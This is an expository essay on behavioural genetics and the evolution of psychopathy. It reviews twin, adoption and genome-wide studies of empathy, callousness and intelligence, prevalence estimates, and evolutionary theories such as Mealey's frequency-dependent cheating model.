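Brain injuries are rare and damage different tissue in each patient, but everyone has genetic differences, so researchers can use them to study ordinary people. If the variants that make some people more empathic also make them more intelligent, the two traits probably share some causes. Kindness and intelligence have more room to vary independently if the variants are mostly different. Geneticists have studied empathy, callousness and antisocial behaviour much more than kindness itself, so the evidence is indirect.

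### How do twin studies work?

Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other in some trait more than fraternal twins do, genes are the likely reason.

Researchers divide the differences between people into three shares. Heritability is the share associated with genetic differences. The shared environment covers non-genetic influences that make children in the same family alike, such as their parents' income. The third share covers everything else that makes twins in one home differ, including separate friends, illnesses and measurement error.

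Call the correlation between identical twins rMZ and the correlation between fraternal twins rDZ (for "monozygotic" and "dizygotic"). Identical twins have all their genes and their home in common, so rMZ equals heritability plus shared environment. Fraternal twins have half the genes and all of the home in common, so rDZ equals half the heritability plus shared environment. Subtracting rDZ from rMZ leaves half the heritability, which gives three formulas:

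- heritability = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- shared environment = 2rDZ − rMZ
- the rest = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins correlate at .50 on a test of empathy and fraternal twins at .26. Heritability is then 2 × (.50 − .26) = 48%, shared environment is 2 × .26 − .50 = 2%, and the remaining 50% is whatever makes identical twins differ.

The method assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the formula overestimates heritability. The method also assumes that parents don't choose each other for the trait. If kind people tended to marry each other, fraternal twins would share more than half of the relevant variants, and the formula would count some of their genetic resemblance as shared environment. Partner choice probably isn't a big problem for estimates of kindness. Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust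 inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, inferred a genetic correlation of only 0.02 between spouses for agreeableness, compared with 0.37 for education in an earlier study.

### How heritable are empathy and callousness?

*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled the twin studies and estimated the heritability of affective empathy at 48.3% (margin of error 41.3% to 50.6%) and of cognitive empathy at 26.9% (18.1% to 35.8%). Shared environment accounted for 11.9% of the differences in cognitive empathy when researchers measured it with performance tests.

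A trait can look less heritable because the test for it is noisy, since random errors make even identical twins differ. The gap in heritability between the two kinds of empathy therefore doesn't by itself show that they have different genetic causes. Warrier, Grasby and colleagues (2017), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of cognitive empathy*, gave 749 Australian twins a short version of the Eyes Test, in which people see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Heritability was 28%. When 259 participants retook the test nearly two years later, their two scores correlated at only 0.47. If all of that instability were measurement error, the heritability of the underlying ability would be .28 / .47, or about 60%. This is an overcorrection, because people's abilities do change in two years, but noise could still account for much of the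 gap.

The genes that affect empathy may also differ from those that affect helping. In *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008), researchers watched how 409 pairs of twins reacted when their mother or an examiner pretended to be in pain. Between 14 and 36 months of age, genetic effects on empathy grew and the effects of shared environment shrank. More empathic children also helped more, but this link was mainly due to environmental effects. Since kindness has to move people to act, finding that empathy is highly heritable doesn't show that kindness is too.

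Callousness seems to be at least as heritable as affective empathy. In 2005 Essi Viding and her colleagues studied seven-year-old twins whose teachers had rated their callous-unemotional traits. For each child with an extreme score, they checked how close the other twin's score was to the average. Identical twins scored much further from the average than fraternal twins did, and from this difference they estimated a heritability of 67%. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* cites this estimate alongside later studies. The estimate applies to the gap between very callous children and the average, which needn't have the same causes as differences among ordinary children.

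Viding and her colleagues then compared two groups of children with high levels of antisocial behaviour. The heritability of that behaviour was 81% in children who were also callous and unemotional, and 30% in those who were not, for whom shared environment mattered more. Children who behave equally badly may therefore do so for different reasons, which makes antisocial behaviour a poor measure of callousness in genetic studies.

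*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* summarises later reviews that put the heritability of these traits in young people at 36% to 78%. Few of the studies found much effect of shared environment. However, *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Psychopathy* (Slawinski, Carsten and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 16 twin samples, found that shared environment was an important influence on the callous and manipulative side of psychopathy in childhood and adolescence, though not in adulthood. It had no such effect on the antisocial side. This fits poorly with the theory that callousness is mostly genetic while antisocial behaviour comes from both genes and surroundings.

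Adoption provides a different test, because adopted children get their genes from one family and their upbringing from another. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported that toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour tended to be more callous-unemotional, even though the mothers had little or no contact with them. Toddlers whose adoptive mothers praised and encouraged them more were less callous, and this encouragement also weakened the inherited risk. Pregnancy could explain part of the link with biological mothers, who carried the children before adoption. But shared genes, a common objection to research on parenting, can't explain the link with adoptive mothers.

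Twin and adoption studies give good evidence that genes contribute to differences in empathy and callousness. By itself, the heritability of these traits doesn't show whether the same genes affect intelligence.

### Do the same variants affect empathy and intelligence?

A genome-wide association study compares people's scores on a trait with their DNA at millions of points where people commonly differ. Almost every variant has a tiny effect, but researchers can combine the effects to estimate how much of the variation in the trait is associated with common variants. They can also estimate the genetic correlation between two traits, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how far the same variants influence both. The two traits can be measured in different groups, because the method compares variants' effects, not individuals' scores.

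Random errors in a test lower its heritability but shouldn't systematically change its genetic correlation with another trait, because they weaken the apparent effect of every genetic variant by about the same proportion. They mostly make the estimated correlation less precise.

Warrier, Grasby and colleagues combined Eyes Test results from 89,553 people, nearly all customers of the genetics company 23andMe. Scores had a genetic correlation of 0.34 with childhood cognitive aptitude, 0.34 with educational attainment and 0.40 with years of college. A correlation of 0.34 means that about 12% of the genetic variance is shared (0.34 squared), so the genetic influences on reading mental states from eyes and on intelligence overlap but are mostly separate.

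The Eyes Test partly measures vocabulary, as Warrier and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who doesn't know a word for a mental state can't match it to a face. Genetic variants that help people learn words would improve their scores without making them better at reading people.

A test that uses fewer words gave a similar result. *Genetic contribution to 'theory of mind' in adolescence* (Warrier and Baron-Cohen, 2018) used data from 4,577 British 13-year-olds who watched short animations of a moving triangle and rated whether it was happy, sad, angry or scared. The researchers calculated polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of a person's genetic variants to predict a trait. Polygenic scores for cognitive aptitude explained up to 0.8% of the differences in performance, and those for the Eyes Test explained up to 0.3%. Both figures are tiny, as is usual for polygenic scores, but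 both links were statistically significant. Since nearly all 13-year-olds know the word "angry", vocabulary probably doesn't fully explain why cognitive empathy and intelligence share genetic influences.

*Genome-wide association study of emotional empathy in children* (Woodbury-Smith, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) found that polygenic scores for education were slightly correlated with how well 4,780 eight-year-olds could tell whether faces in photographs looked happy, sad, angry or fearful. The paper calls this "emotional empathy", but a child can recognize an expression without feeling anything, so the study is further evidence about cognitive rather than affective empathy.

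*Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier, Toro and colleagues, 2018) provides most of the evidence on caring. It used the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire on which 46,861 customers of 23andMe described their own empathy. Unlike scores on the Eyes Test, their scores had no significant genetic correlation with educational attainment. The genetic correlation between the two measures was only 0.18, so they share few genetic influences, although both are supposed to measure empathy.

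In the study of 13-year-olds, polygenic scores for self-reported empathy also did not predict how well the children read the triangles, explaining at most 0.03% of the differences. Comparing these scores with those for the Eyes Test and cognitive aptitude is not entirely fair, because the original study of self-reported empathy was much smaller, which makes its polygenic scores less accurate.

These results fit the idea that understanding people draws on the same abilities as other kinds of thinking, while caring about them mostly doesn't. That would be good evidence that kindness and intelligence vary independently, but its strength depends on how well a questionnaire measures caring.

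### Is the result for self-reported empathy reliable?

The Empathy Quotient has questions on both cognitive and affective empathy, so it isn't a pure measure of either. If people could report their cognitive empathy accurately, the cognitive questions should have produced some positive genetic correlation with education. The more likely explanation for the lack of one is that people are poor judges of how well they read others, as earlier research comparing questionnaires with tests suggests. The affective questions may also have a negative correlation that cancels it out.

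The questionnaire may also measure sociability. Its genetic correlation with extraversion was 0.45, much higher than with the Eyes Test. Outgoing people might describe themselves as empathic because they often spend time with others and enjoy it. As with Williams syndrome, sociability is not the same as kindness.

But self-reports may be more than flattery. In Estonia, Schwaba and colleagues compared 73,983 people's descriptions of their own personalities with descriptions of 20,269 people by someone close to them. For agreeableness, the genetic correlation between the two was .95, so the genetic variants that lead people to describe themselves as agreeable are almost the same as those that lead people close to them to describe them that way. The same may be true of empathy, though we can't infer that from agreeableness alone.

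Common variants accounted for only 11% of the differences in self-reported empathy, while twin studies suggest a total heritability of about a third. Genetic correlations based on common variants leave out the effects of rarer ones. The standard error on the correlation with the Eyes Test was 0.06. If the estimate for education was about as precise, a true correlation of 0.1 could easily have come out as nonsignificant, though one as large as 0.34 probably would not have.

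Education is also an imperfect substitute for intelligence. Savage (2018) reports a genetic correlation of 0.73 between them. Even if empathy had a genetic correlation of zero with education, its correlation with intelligence could in principle be anything from about −0.68 to 0.68. But a strong positive correlation would require the other traits that keep people in school, such as persistence, to be genetically correlated with lower empathy. There is weak evidence of the opposite. Self-reported empathy had a genetic correlation of 0.39 with conscientiousness, although this wasn't significant after Warrier and colleagues corrected for the number of traits they tested. If the same variants make people conscientious, empathic and likely to stay in school, empathy could even have a slightly negative genetic correlation with intelligence despite having none with education.

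A genetic study of compassion on its own would help. Schwaba and colleagues had data from 611,037 people on agreeableness, which covers compassion, respectfulness and trust. Common genetic variants accounted for only 4.8% of the differences in agreeableness, the lowest figure for any of the five broad personality traits. This is partly because different agreeableness questionnaires seem to measure somewhat different things, with an average genetic correlation of .68 between them. Stanek and Ones found that compassion is associated with higher mental ability and politeness mostly with lower ability, so a genetic study that combines the two could miss opposite links with intelligence.

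### Why do the genetics of antisocial behaviour look different?

Antisocial behaviour has a clear genetic link with lower intelligence. In *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior*, Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues (2022) pooled 28 samples with 85,359 people and found that antisocial behaviour had genetic correlations of −0.40 with intelligence and −0.46 with education. An earlier, smaller study by the same consortium, *Genome wide association studies of a broad spectrum of antisocial behavior*, found a genetic correlation of −0.52 with education.

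| Trait | Genetic correlation with education | Genetic correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes Test | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Self-reported empathy | not significant | not tested |
| Antisocial behaviour | −0.46 | −0.40 |

The last row would be stronger evidence that kindness and intelligence have causes in common if antisocial behaviour were simply a lack of kindness. But Tielbeek and colleagues combined measures such as aggression, delinquency and symptoms of conduct disorder, none of which requires a lack of concern for others. A hot-tempered teenager, for example, may hit someone and feel terrible afterwards. Foresight can also keep a callous person out of trouble, so genetic variants that improve foresight could reduce antisocial behaviour without changing concern for others.

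The other genetic correlations in the study also suggest something broader than callousness. Antisocial behaviour correlated at 0.63 with depression, 0.47 with insomnia, 0.54 with smoking and −0.58 with age at the birth of a first child. Variants that affect impulsiveness or distress, or that are associated with growing up poor, might produce these results. Even within antisocial behaviour, the genetic influences vary. Tielbeek and colleagues cite a genetic correlation of only 0.38 between aggression and non-aggressive rule-breaking.

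Callousness shares many genetic influences with antisocial behaviour. *Genetic and environmental influences on psychopathy trait dimensions* (2003), a twin study, found a correlation of .74 between the genetic influences on an antisocial scale and those on a scale of emotional detachment. This correlation is too low to establish that the genetic link between antisocial behaviour and intelligence extends to callousness. If detachment has a genetic correlation of .74 with antisocial behaviour, and antisocial behaviour has one of −.40 with intelligence, then the genetic correlation between detachment and intelligence could lie anywhere from about −.91 to .32. A negative value is more likely than a positive one, but these two figures alone can't rule out zero.

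The link between antisocial behaviour and education may also arise partly from who marries whom. If well-educated people tend to marry partners who stay out of trouble, their children will often inherit both variants that help at school and variants that reduce antisocial behaviour. Over generations, this would create a genetic correlation even if no single variant affected both traits. Parents can also create one through the home they provide, because those who pass on variants linked to education often live in safer neighbourhoods with better schools. Comparing siblings helps with this problem, since chance determines which of their parents' variants each child inherits. Schwaba and colleagues found that such comparisons changed the results for personality very little, so the genetic findings on agreeableness are probably more trustworthy in this respect than those on education.

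The genetic evidence doesn't support the view that kindness and intelligence have nothing in common. Intelligence has a moderate genetic link with understanding others and with staying out of trouble, both of which a selfish person could also find useful. The measure closest to caring about others shows no clear genetic link with intelligence, but the evidence for this is one large study of a questionnaire that also measures other things.

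### What does heritability leave open?

Heritability measures how much genetic differences account for the variation in a trait within one population, not how much the trait itself depends on genes. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two legs lost one through accident or illness.

Theory of mind may be a similar case. Warrier and Baron-Cohen point out that it develops in much the same way in different cultures, which is evidence that the capacity is universal. They suggest that it could therefore be partly heritable, but this doesn't follow, because a universal capacity can have any heritability. They cite a study of 1,116 five-year-olds in which shared environment accounted for most of the differences in theory of mind, yet all of those children could still have inherited the ability to develop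 it.

Heritability also depends on circumstances. If all children had equally loving homes, one source of differences in empathy would disappear, and its heritability would rise although nobody's genes had changed. Nor does high heritability make a trait fixed. Short-sightedness is highly heritable, and glasses correct it. (Whether parenting programmes can do as much for callous children is a question about treatment.)

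Genetic correlations are no better than ordinary ones at revealing mechanisms. Two traits can depend on the same mechanism but show no genetic correlation because that mechanism hardly differs between people. And a gene that affects eyesight could create a genetic correlation between how well children read and how well they recognise faces, although the two abilities otherwise work separately.

Twin studies also can't settle whether minds lack kindness by default. If everyone had an identical copy of Byrnes's hypothetical compassion circuit, it would contribute nothing to the heritability of kindness, even if nobody could be kind without it. A heritability of 48% for affective empathy is equally compatible with the opposite view, that children learn to care about others with the same general abilities they use to learn everything else, and that genes merely make some children more sensitive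 to other people's feelings.

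## How often does evolution fail to produce kindness, and is it a failure?

Heritability concerns why people differ, not how many of them lack kindness. If one person in a hundred lacked it, and each case counted as a failure of natural selection, we might say that selection produces kindness about 99% of the time. But the count depends heavily on the method, and whether these cases are failures depends on why selection hasn't removed the trait.

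### How common is psychopathy?

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 16 samples of adults outside prisons and clinics, with 11,497 people in total. Their overall estimate was 4.5%, but it varied widely with the method and the people tested:

| Group of studies | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| PCL-R or its screening version | 1.2% |
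| Other instruments, mostly questionnaires | 5.4% |
| Community samples | 1.9% |
| University students | 8.1% |
| Employees of companies and other organisations | 12.9% |
| Men | 7.9% |
| Women | 2.9% |

The figure for employees rests on three studies with 668 people, one of which reported a rate of 21% among Australian purchasing professionals. That study counted anyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average on a questionnaire. Such a rule labels 6.7% of the general population as psychopaths by definition, as Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*. The purchasing professionals may still be unusual, but the 21% isn't comparable with a rate from the PCL-R. When Paul Babiak and colleagues used the PCL-R on 203 American managers and executives, 3.9%, or about eight people, scored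 at least 30.

Studies of ordinary households find much lower rates. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009), by Jeremy Coid and colleagues, used the screening version of the checklist with 638 people in England, Wales and Scotland. It put the prevalence at 0.6%, with a margin of error from 0.2% to 1.6%. The survey used a cut-off of 13, which researchers who study prisoners usually treat as a sign of milder, "subclinical" psychopathy. At the stricter cut-off of 18, the rate falls to about 0.1%.

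Household surveys leave out prisoners, and psychopathy is far more common in prison. In the North American samples used to set the norms for the PCL-R, 15.7% of male prisoners and 10.3% of female prisoners scored 30 or more. But prisoners make up less than 1% of the population even in the United States, so including them would raise the national rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

In the Spanish study, 682 participants filled in a general personality questionnaire, and the researchers applied six definitions of psychopathy to the answers so that the results would depend less on any one theory. Each definition required a person to have most of the relevant traits at once, rather than a high total score. The six rates ranged from 0% to 1% and averaged 0.55%. Men and women had similar rates, unlike in the pooled studies, but so few people qualified that the study could easily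 have missed a real difference.

Estimates for children are even less settled. Doctors add the DSM-5 label "limited prosocial emotions" only to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, so a callous child who behaves well doesn't receive it. *Callous and unemotional traits in children and adolescents living in Great Britain* notes that few studies have measured callous-unemotional traits in community samples. In a 2012 study by Rachel Kahn, Paul Frick and colleagues, 10% to 32% of young people with conduct disorder in a community sample met the threshold for these traits, depending on who rated them, as did 2% to 7% of those without the disorder. Most children don't have conduct disorder, so the second group contains many more children.

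None of these figures measures how many people lack kindness. The PCL-R also counts impulsiveness and crime, so it can miss callous people with good self-control. Roughly one adult in a hundred, or fewer, probably has the full combination of psychopathic traits, but the number who are callous could be considerably higher.

### Is there a line between psychopaths and everyone else?

A failure rate is easiest to interpret if people either have kindness or don't. Taxometric studies test whether a trait divides people into such natural categories. If psychopaths are a distinct group, callousness and recklessness should be only weakly related among psychopaths, and only weakly related among everyone else. In an even mixture of the two groups, the traits should be strongly related, because psychopaths would be high in both and the rest low in both. Researchers therefore sort people by a third trait,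 such as deceitfulness, and calculate the relationship at each level. The relationship should peak where the two groups are most evenly mixed, whereas a continuum should produce no such peak.

Jean-Pierre Guay and colleagues applied methods of this kind to the PCL-R scores of 4,865 male prisoners and found a continuum. Sanz-García and colleagues conclude that the research as a whole supports this finding. If so, the cut-off of 30 is a convention, like the height at which we start calling someone tall, and the prevalence of psychopathy depends partly on where researchers set the cut-off.

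Small differences between groups also become large ones near a cut-off. On a bell curve, a cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the mean marks off the top 1%. If the mean moves half a standard deviation towards it, the cut-off is only 1.83 standard deviations away, and 3.4% of people are past it. The average person in the new population would be at about the 69th percentile of the old one, a noticeable but modest change, yet the number of "psychopaths" would have more than tripled. (Real checklist scores don't follow a bell curve, since most people in the general population score close to zero, but the tail is still sensitive to small shifts.)

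Psychopathy rates of 7.9% in men and 2.9% in women could come from a moderate difference in averages. If the trait follows a bell curve of the same width in both sexes, averages about half a standard deviation apart would produce those rates. Most men and women would then have fairly similar levels of the trait, so the rates need not mean that something goes wrong in men nearly three times as often.

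The count is very different when it is based on behaviour. Christoph Engel's *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011) pooled more than a hundred dictator-game experiments, in which about 36% of players gave nothing. Players may do this for reasons other than callousness. They may see the money as fair payment for turning up, assume that the other player is no worse off than they are, or prefer to give to someone in need. The same person might jump into a river to save the stranger they gave nothing. Psychopathic traits are associated with smaller offers in some of these games, but selfishness over a few dollars is far too common to be a sign of psychopathy.

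### Is callousness the result of harmful mutations?

The simplest explanation of why some people lack kindness is that their capacity for it is broken. Copying errors in DNA constantly create harmful variants, and natural selection removes them only gradually. A variant's frequency settles at the level where errors add new copies as fast as selection removes them.

Suppose each copy of a gene has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a damaging mutation in each generation, and a single damaged copy makes a person callous and reduces their number of children by 10%. If a share *q* of all copies is damaged, selection removes about 0.1 × *q* per generation and mutation adds about 0.00001. The share stops changing when these are equal, which happens when *q* is 0.00001 / 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. In general, the share of damaged copies is roughly the mutation rate divided by the proportional reduction in children.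 Since everyone has two copies, about 1 person in 5,000 would be callous because of this gene.

That is far fewer than 1 in 100, so mutations in one gene can't plausibly explain psychopathy. It would take about 50 such genes, each able to cause callousness on its own. If the mutations reduced fitness by only 2%, ten genes would be enough. More realistically, hundreds or thousands of variants each make people slightly more callous, which would also explain why psychopathy is a continuum. This fits what geneticists have found for most personality traits.

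*Is Psychopathy a Harmful Dysfunction?* (Jurjako, 2018) discusses a well-known definition on which a disorder is a harmful condition caused by an internal mechanism failing to do what natural selection shaped it to do. If people have machinery for caring about others and mutations damage it, psychopathy is a disorder in this sense, and "failure rate" has its ordinary meaning. The rate would depend on how many genes the machinery needs and how strongly selection removes harmful mutations in them. A more complicated mechanism would fail more often, even if kindness were just as useful.

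But this account assumes that natural selection favoured caring about others. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary proposals, observes that altruism, not selfishness, has been the real puzzle for biologists. Harming or exploiting others can often help an animal reproduce, so a lack of concern for them isn't necessarily a fault.

### Could callousness be a strategy that works only when it is rare?

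In 1995 the psychologist Linda Mealey proposed that some people with psychopathy are a product of natural selection rather than a failure of it. In her theory, "primary" psychopaths inherit a disposition to cheat and lack the social emotions, such as guilt and loyalty, that would hold them back, while "secondary" psychopaths cheat in response to their circumstances. She argued that primary psychopathy persists through frequency-dependent selection, because cheating gives a reproductive advantage as long as few people do it.

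A simple game shows how this could work. Suppose a share *p* of the population are cheats, and the rest cooperate. Anyone who meets a cooperator gains a benefit *b*, so everyone gains (1 − *p*)*b* on average. Cooperating costs *c*. Cheats don't pay that cost, but they pay another one, *kp*, which rises with the number of cheats because people become warier and punish cheating more. The average payoffs are:

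- cooperators: (1 − *p*)*b* − *c*
- cheats: (1 − *p*)*b* − *kp*

Cheats and cooperators earn the same when *kp* = *c*, or *p* = *c* / *k*. With *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and *k* = 50, that is 2%. If 1% of people are cheats, cheats earn 9.4 and cooperators 8.9, so cheats have more children and become more common. If 4% are cheats, cheats earn 7.6 and cooperators 8.6, so cheats become rarer. The population settles at 2% cheats, where both earn 8.8.

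Calling the 2% a "failure rate" is misleading, because the cheats aren't defective and do exactly as well as everyone else. The rate reflects how much individuals lose by cooperating or cheating, not how reliably genes build a kind brain. The group would do better without cheats, since everyone would then earn 9. But selection doesn't remove them, because it depends on how well each type does compared with the other.

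The rarity of psychopathy is weak evidence for this theory, though supporters often cite it as a successful prediction, because the model can produce almost any rate. If *k* were 10 instead of 50, the same calculation would give 10%. Nobody has measured *c* or *k* in the small groups in which humans evolved, so the theory doesn't predict 1% in particular. The mutation account also predicts that psychopathy is rare.

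A more serious problem is that the best-known examples of frequency-dependent strategies in animals involve distinct types. Among bluegill sunfish, large males guard nests while small "sneaker" males dart in to fertilise eggs. Callousness varies continuously and depends on many genes, so people don't divide into cheats and cooperators in the same way. This doesn't refute the theory, because the game determines only how much cheating there is, not who does it. In the example, 2% of people might always cheat, or everyone might cheat 2% of the time, or people might vary in how readily they cheat. Only the first version involves a distinct type of person who lacks kindness.

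Reputation is another difficulty. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* describes Mealey's own point that a fixed habit of cheating can harm the cheat when people deal with each other repeatedly, since others learn to avoid them. Our ancestors probably lived mostly in small groups of hunter-gatherers who shared food, knew each other well and shunned those who didn't cooperate. A cheat can move on more easily in a modern city. If cheating harmed cheats in this way for most of human history, *k* was high, and a fixed strategy of cheating would have been very rare.

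### Could it be a response to harsh surroundings?

Mealey's secondary psychopaths suggest a third explanation. Perhaps nearly everyone is born able to become either caring or callous, and early experience influences which. A child who grows up among people who keep their promises gains by trusting and being trusted, while a child surrounded by violence and theft may do better by feeling less, taking what is available and not counting on anyone. In one version of this idea, Marco Del Giudice and colleagues' adaptive calibration model, severe early stress can lead the body to dampen its stress response. This protects the child from constant alarm but also makes them less sensitive to danger and other people's disapproval.

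The largest relevant study is *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries* (Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues, 2025). It used questionnaires from about 1.8 million people in 183 countries to measure the "dark factor", a general willingness to pursue one's own interests at others' expense. This factor is what traits such as egoism and psychopathy have in common, so it is closer to a lack of kindness than a PCL-R total is. The study compared countries' average scores with an index of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence, and made a similar comparison among the 50 American states using data from about 144,000 people.

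People in places with worse conditions tended to score higher on the dark factor. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), averages were higher in Indonesia and Mexico than in Denmark and New Zealand, and higher in Louisiana and Nevada than in Utah and Vermont. BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science* describes the correlation as small and explains that the researchers used conditions from 20 years before the survey to reduce the chance that they were seeing selfish people's effect on society rather than society's effect on them.

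The time lag does less to establish cause than it seems, because corrupt or unequal countries usually remain so for decades. If selfish people make a country corrupt, it was probably corrupt 20 years ago too. Someone in a corrupt country may also agree that people must look after themselves because it is true there, not because they care less about others. Since the study compared averages for whole societies, it can't show that the people who suffered most became the most callous.

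Dolan (2025), in *Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries*, reports similar findings for conditions during childhood, including natural disasters and skewed sex ratios. The link with disasters is harder to explain by reverse causation, because people's personalities don't cause events such as earthquakes. But disasters are also more destructive in poor countries, so poverty could contribute to the link, and the number of countries to compare is limited.

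If callousness is a response to harsh surroundings, its frequency depends mainly on how many people grew up in them. Prevalence could be 1% in one country and 3% in another without any difference in genes or any fault in development. Even a weak effect of surroundings could matter, because a small shift in a society's average callousness produces a proportionally much larger change in the number of people at the extreme. Societies could also lower the rate, although whether better parenting or treatment can do so is a separate question.

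### Does psychopathy look like a fault in development?

The mutation account can be tested by looking at handedness. Genes and events that disrupt a developing brain often have other effects, such as making left- or mixed-handedness more likely. People with schizophrenia are left- or mixed-handed more often than other people, and Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Non-right-handedness is more common across multiple mental health conditions*, reports a review of meta-analyses that found the same for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders in general. If psychopathy is another such disorder, people with psychopathy should also be left- or mixed-handed more often.

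Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, pooled 16 comparisons of handedness with 1,818 people and found no clear link to psychopathy. In community samples, people high in psychopathy were almost exactly as likely to be right-handed as people low in it. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations after the researchers gave less weight to one unusually large study. Psychopathic and non-psychopathic offenders differed by 0.09, and psychiatric patients with and without psychopathy by −0.10. None of these differences was statistically significant.

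Pullman and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the view that psychopathy is a disorder and give some support to the view that it is a strategy. The first conclusion is fair, but the results aren't strong evidence against a disorder either. People with schizophrenia differ from others in handedness by only about 0.24 standard deviations. The margin of error for the community samples runs from −0.24 to 0.26, so psychopathy could be as strongly linked to handedness as schizophrenia is. A mutation that affected only the ability to care about others also might not affect handedness.

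Their most striking result is even less certain. Among offenders, those high in the callous and manipulative factor 1 seemed less likely than others to be left- or mixed-handed (−0.27), while those high in the impulsive and antisocial factor 2 seemed more likely (0.16). This would fit a theory that callousness is a healthy strategy and impulsiveness is a sign of damage. But both margins of error just include zero, and the factor 1 result appeared only after the researchers removed an outlying study that supplied 420 of the 626 participants. With that study included, the difference was 0.10 in the opposite direction.

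Other signs of disrupted development are a little more favourable to the strategy theory. Pullman and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Martin Lalumière and colleagues in which offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer complications at birth and more symmetrical bodies than other offenders. But other offenders are a poor standard of health, since many have had difficult lives from the start. IQ tests provide slight evidence against the theory. Callous people tend to score a little below average, as we would expect if the same harmful mutations affected several mental abilities.

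Researchers have also looked at whom violent people harm. An evolved strategy should spare close relatives, who carry many of the same genes, while a general breakdown might not. *Nepotistic patterns of violent psychopathy* examined the case files of 289 violent men and found that those with higher PCL-R scores tended to have victims less closely related to them. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, defend this as evidence of an evolved strategy. But men high in psychopathy may simply rob more strangers and spend less time with their families. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how often each man had the chance to hurt a relative.

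The two sides of this debate may also be compatible. Pullman and colleagues accept that extreme psychopathy is almost certainly dysfunctional and probably was for our ancestors too. They compare it to a bone that is too dense, since any useful trait can be harmful in excess. Selection might therefore have favoured moderate callousness in some people, while psychopathy in those who score above 30 on the PCL-R is still a failure in the ordinary sense.

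### Do callous people have more children?

The theories make different predictions about fertility. Callous people should leave fewer descendants than others if callousness results from harmful mutations, but about as many if it is a rare strategy whose frequency has stabilized. In Mealey's theory, a clear reproductive advantage would mean that callousness was still becoming more common, although researchers sometimes treat extra children as the best evidence for a strategy.

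*Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (Međedović and Hromatko, 2025) surveyed 690 Croatian adults chosen to represent the population. Psychopathy had almost no correlation with number of children (−.01), but the link was positive after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, social status, size of town and three other dark traits, including sadism (enjoyment of others' suffering). In this adjusted analysis, people high in psychopathy also tended to have their first child slightly earlier. People high in sadism tended to have fewer children and to have their first child later.

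Međedović and Hromatko take this as a sign that selection may now favour psychopathy. Adjusting for age makes sense, because older people have had more time to have children and may have become less reckless. Adjusting for sadism is harder to defend, because sadism and psychopathy correlated at .55, so the analysis in effect estimates how many children callous people would have if they were no more sadistic than others. But natural selection acts on callous people as they are, and if they have no more children than average, their genes won't spread.

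A correlation near zero fits a strategy in balance better than it fits harmful mutations. But contraception has changed how sexual behaviour relates to number of children, and the Croatians averaged 1.36 children each, far fewer than people had for most of human history. Counting children also leaves out whether they survive and have children of their own. Other studies have linked psychopathic traits, especially the impulsive ones, to worse parenting, poorer health and earlier death. Fertility in modern Europe is therefore weak evidence of whether callousness was an evolutionary advantage in the past.

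Some results suggest that callousness improves reproductive success only in certain environments. In a 2017 study of male convicts, Međedović and colleagues found that callous men had more children if they had grown up with parents who abused alcohol or drugs than if they had not. The third account would predict this, though convicts are an unusual group and the study needs repeating elsewhere.

### Do callous people cheat everyone?

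If callous people cheated at every opportunity, others would soon learn to avoid them. A subtler strategy would be to cooperate with people worth keeping as partners and cheat the rest. Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, tested this with volunteers with varying degrees of psychopathic traits. They met in groups of three and talked about anything they liked for ten minutes. Then, without having been told to expect it, each went to a private cubicle and played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two.

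*Body synchrony in triadic interaction*, which uses recordings from the same experiment, gives the rules. Each player had $3 and could keep it or transfer it to the other player, who would receive double. If both transferred, each ended up with $6. If neither did, each kept $3. If only one did, that player got nothing and the other got $9. Since they played only once and in private, a selfish player would keep the money.

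People who scored higher on callousness and manipulation were more likely to keep the money if their partner had often interrupted them, or if the conversation hadn't revealed anything in common, such as a shared acquaintance or field of study. Gervais and colleagues infer that callous people cheat those who are unlikely to be useful to them later. Cheating selectively would let mild psychopathy succeed, even though constant cheating would fail.

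The explanation is plausible, but people with psychopathic traits might simply be quicker to take revenge when an interruption irritates them. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* reports something like this in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Players high in psychopathy cheated no more often than others, either overall or without provocation, but they were quicker to retaliate when a partner cheated them. But retaliation can't explain why callous people were harsher on partners with whom they had nothing in common, so that finding is the better evidence for Gervais and colleagues' theory.

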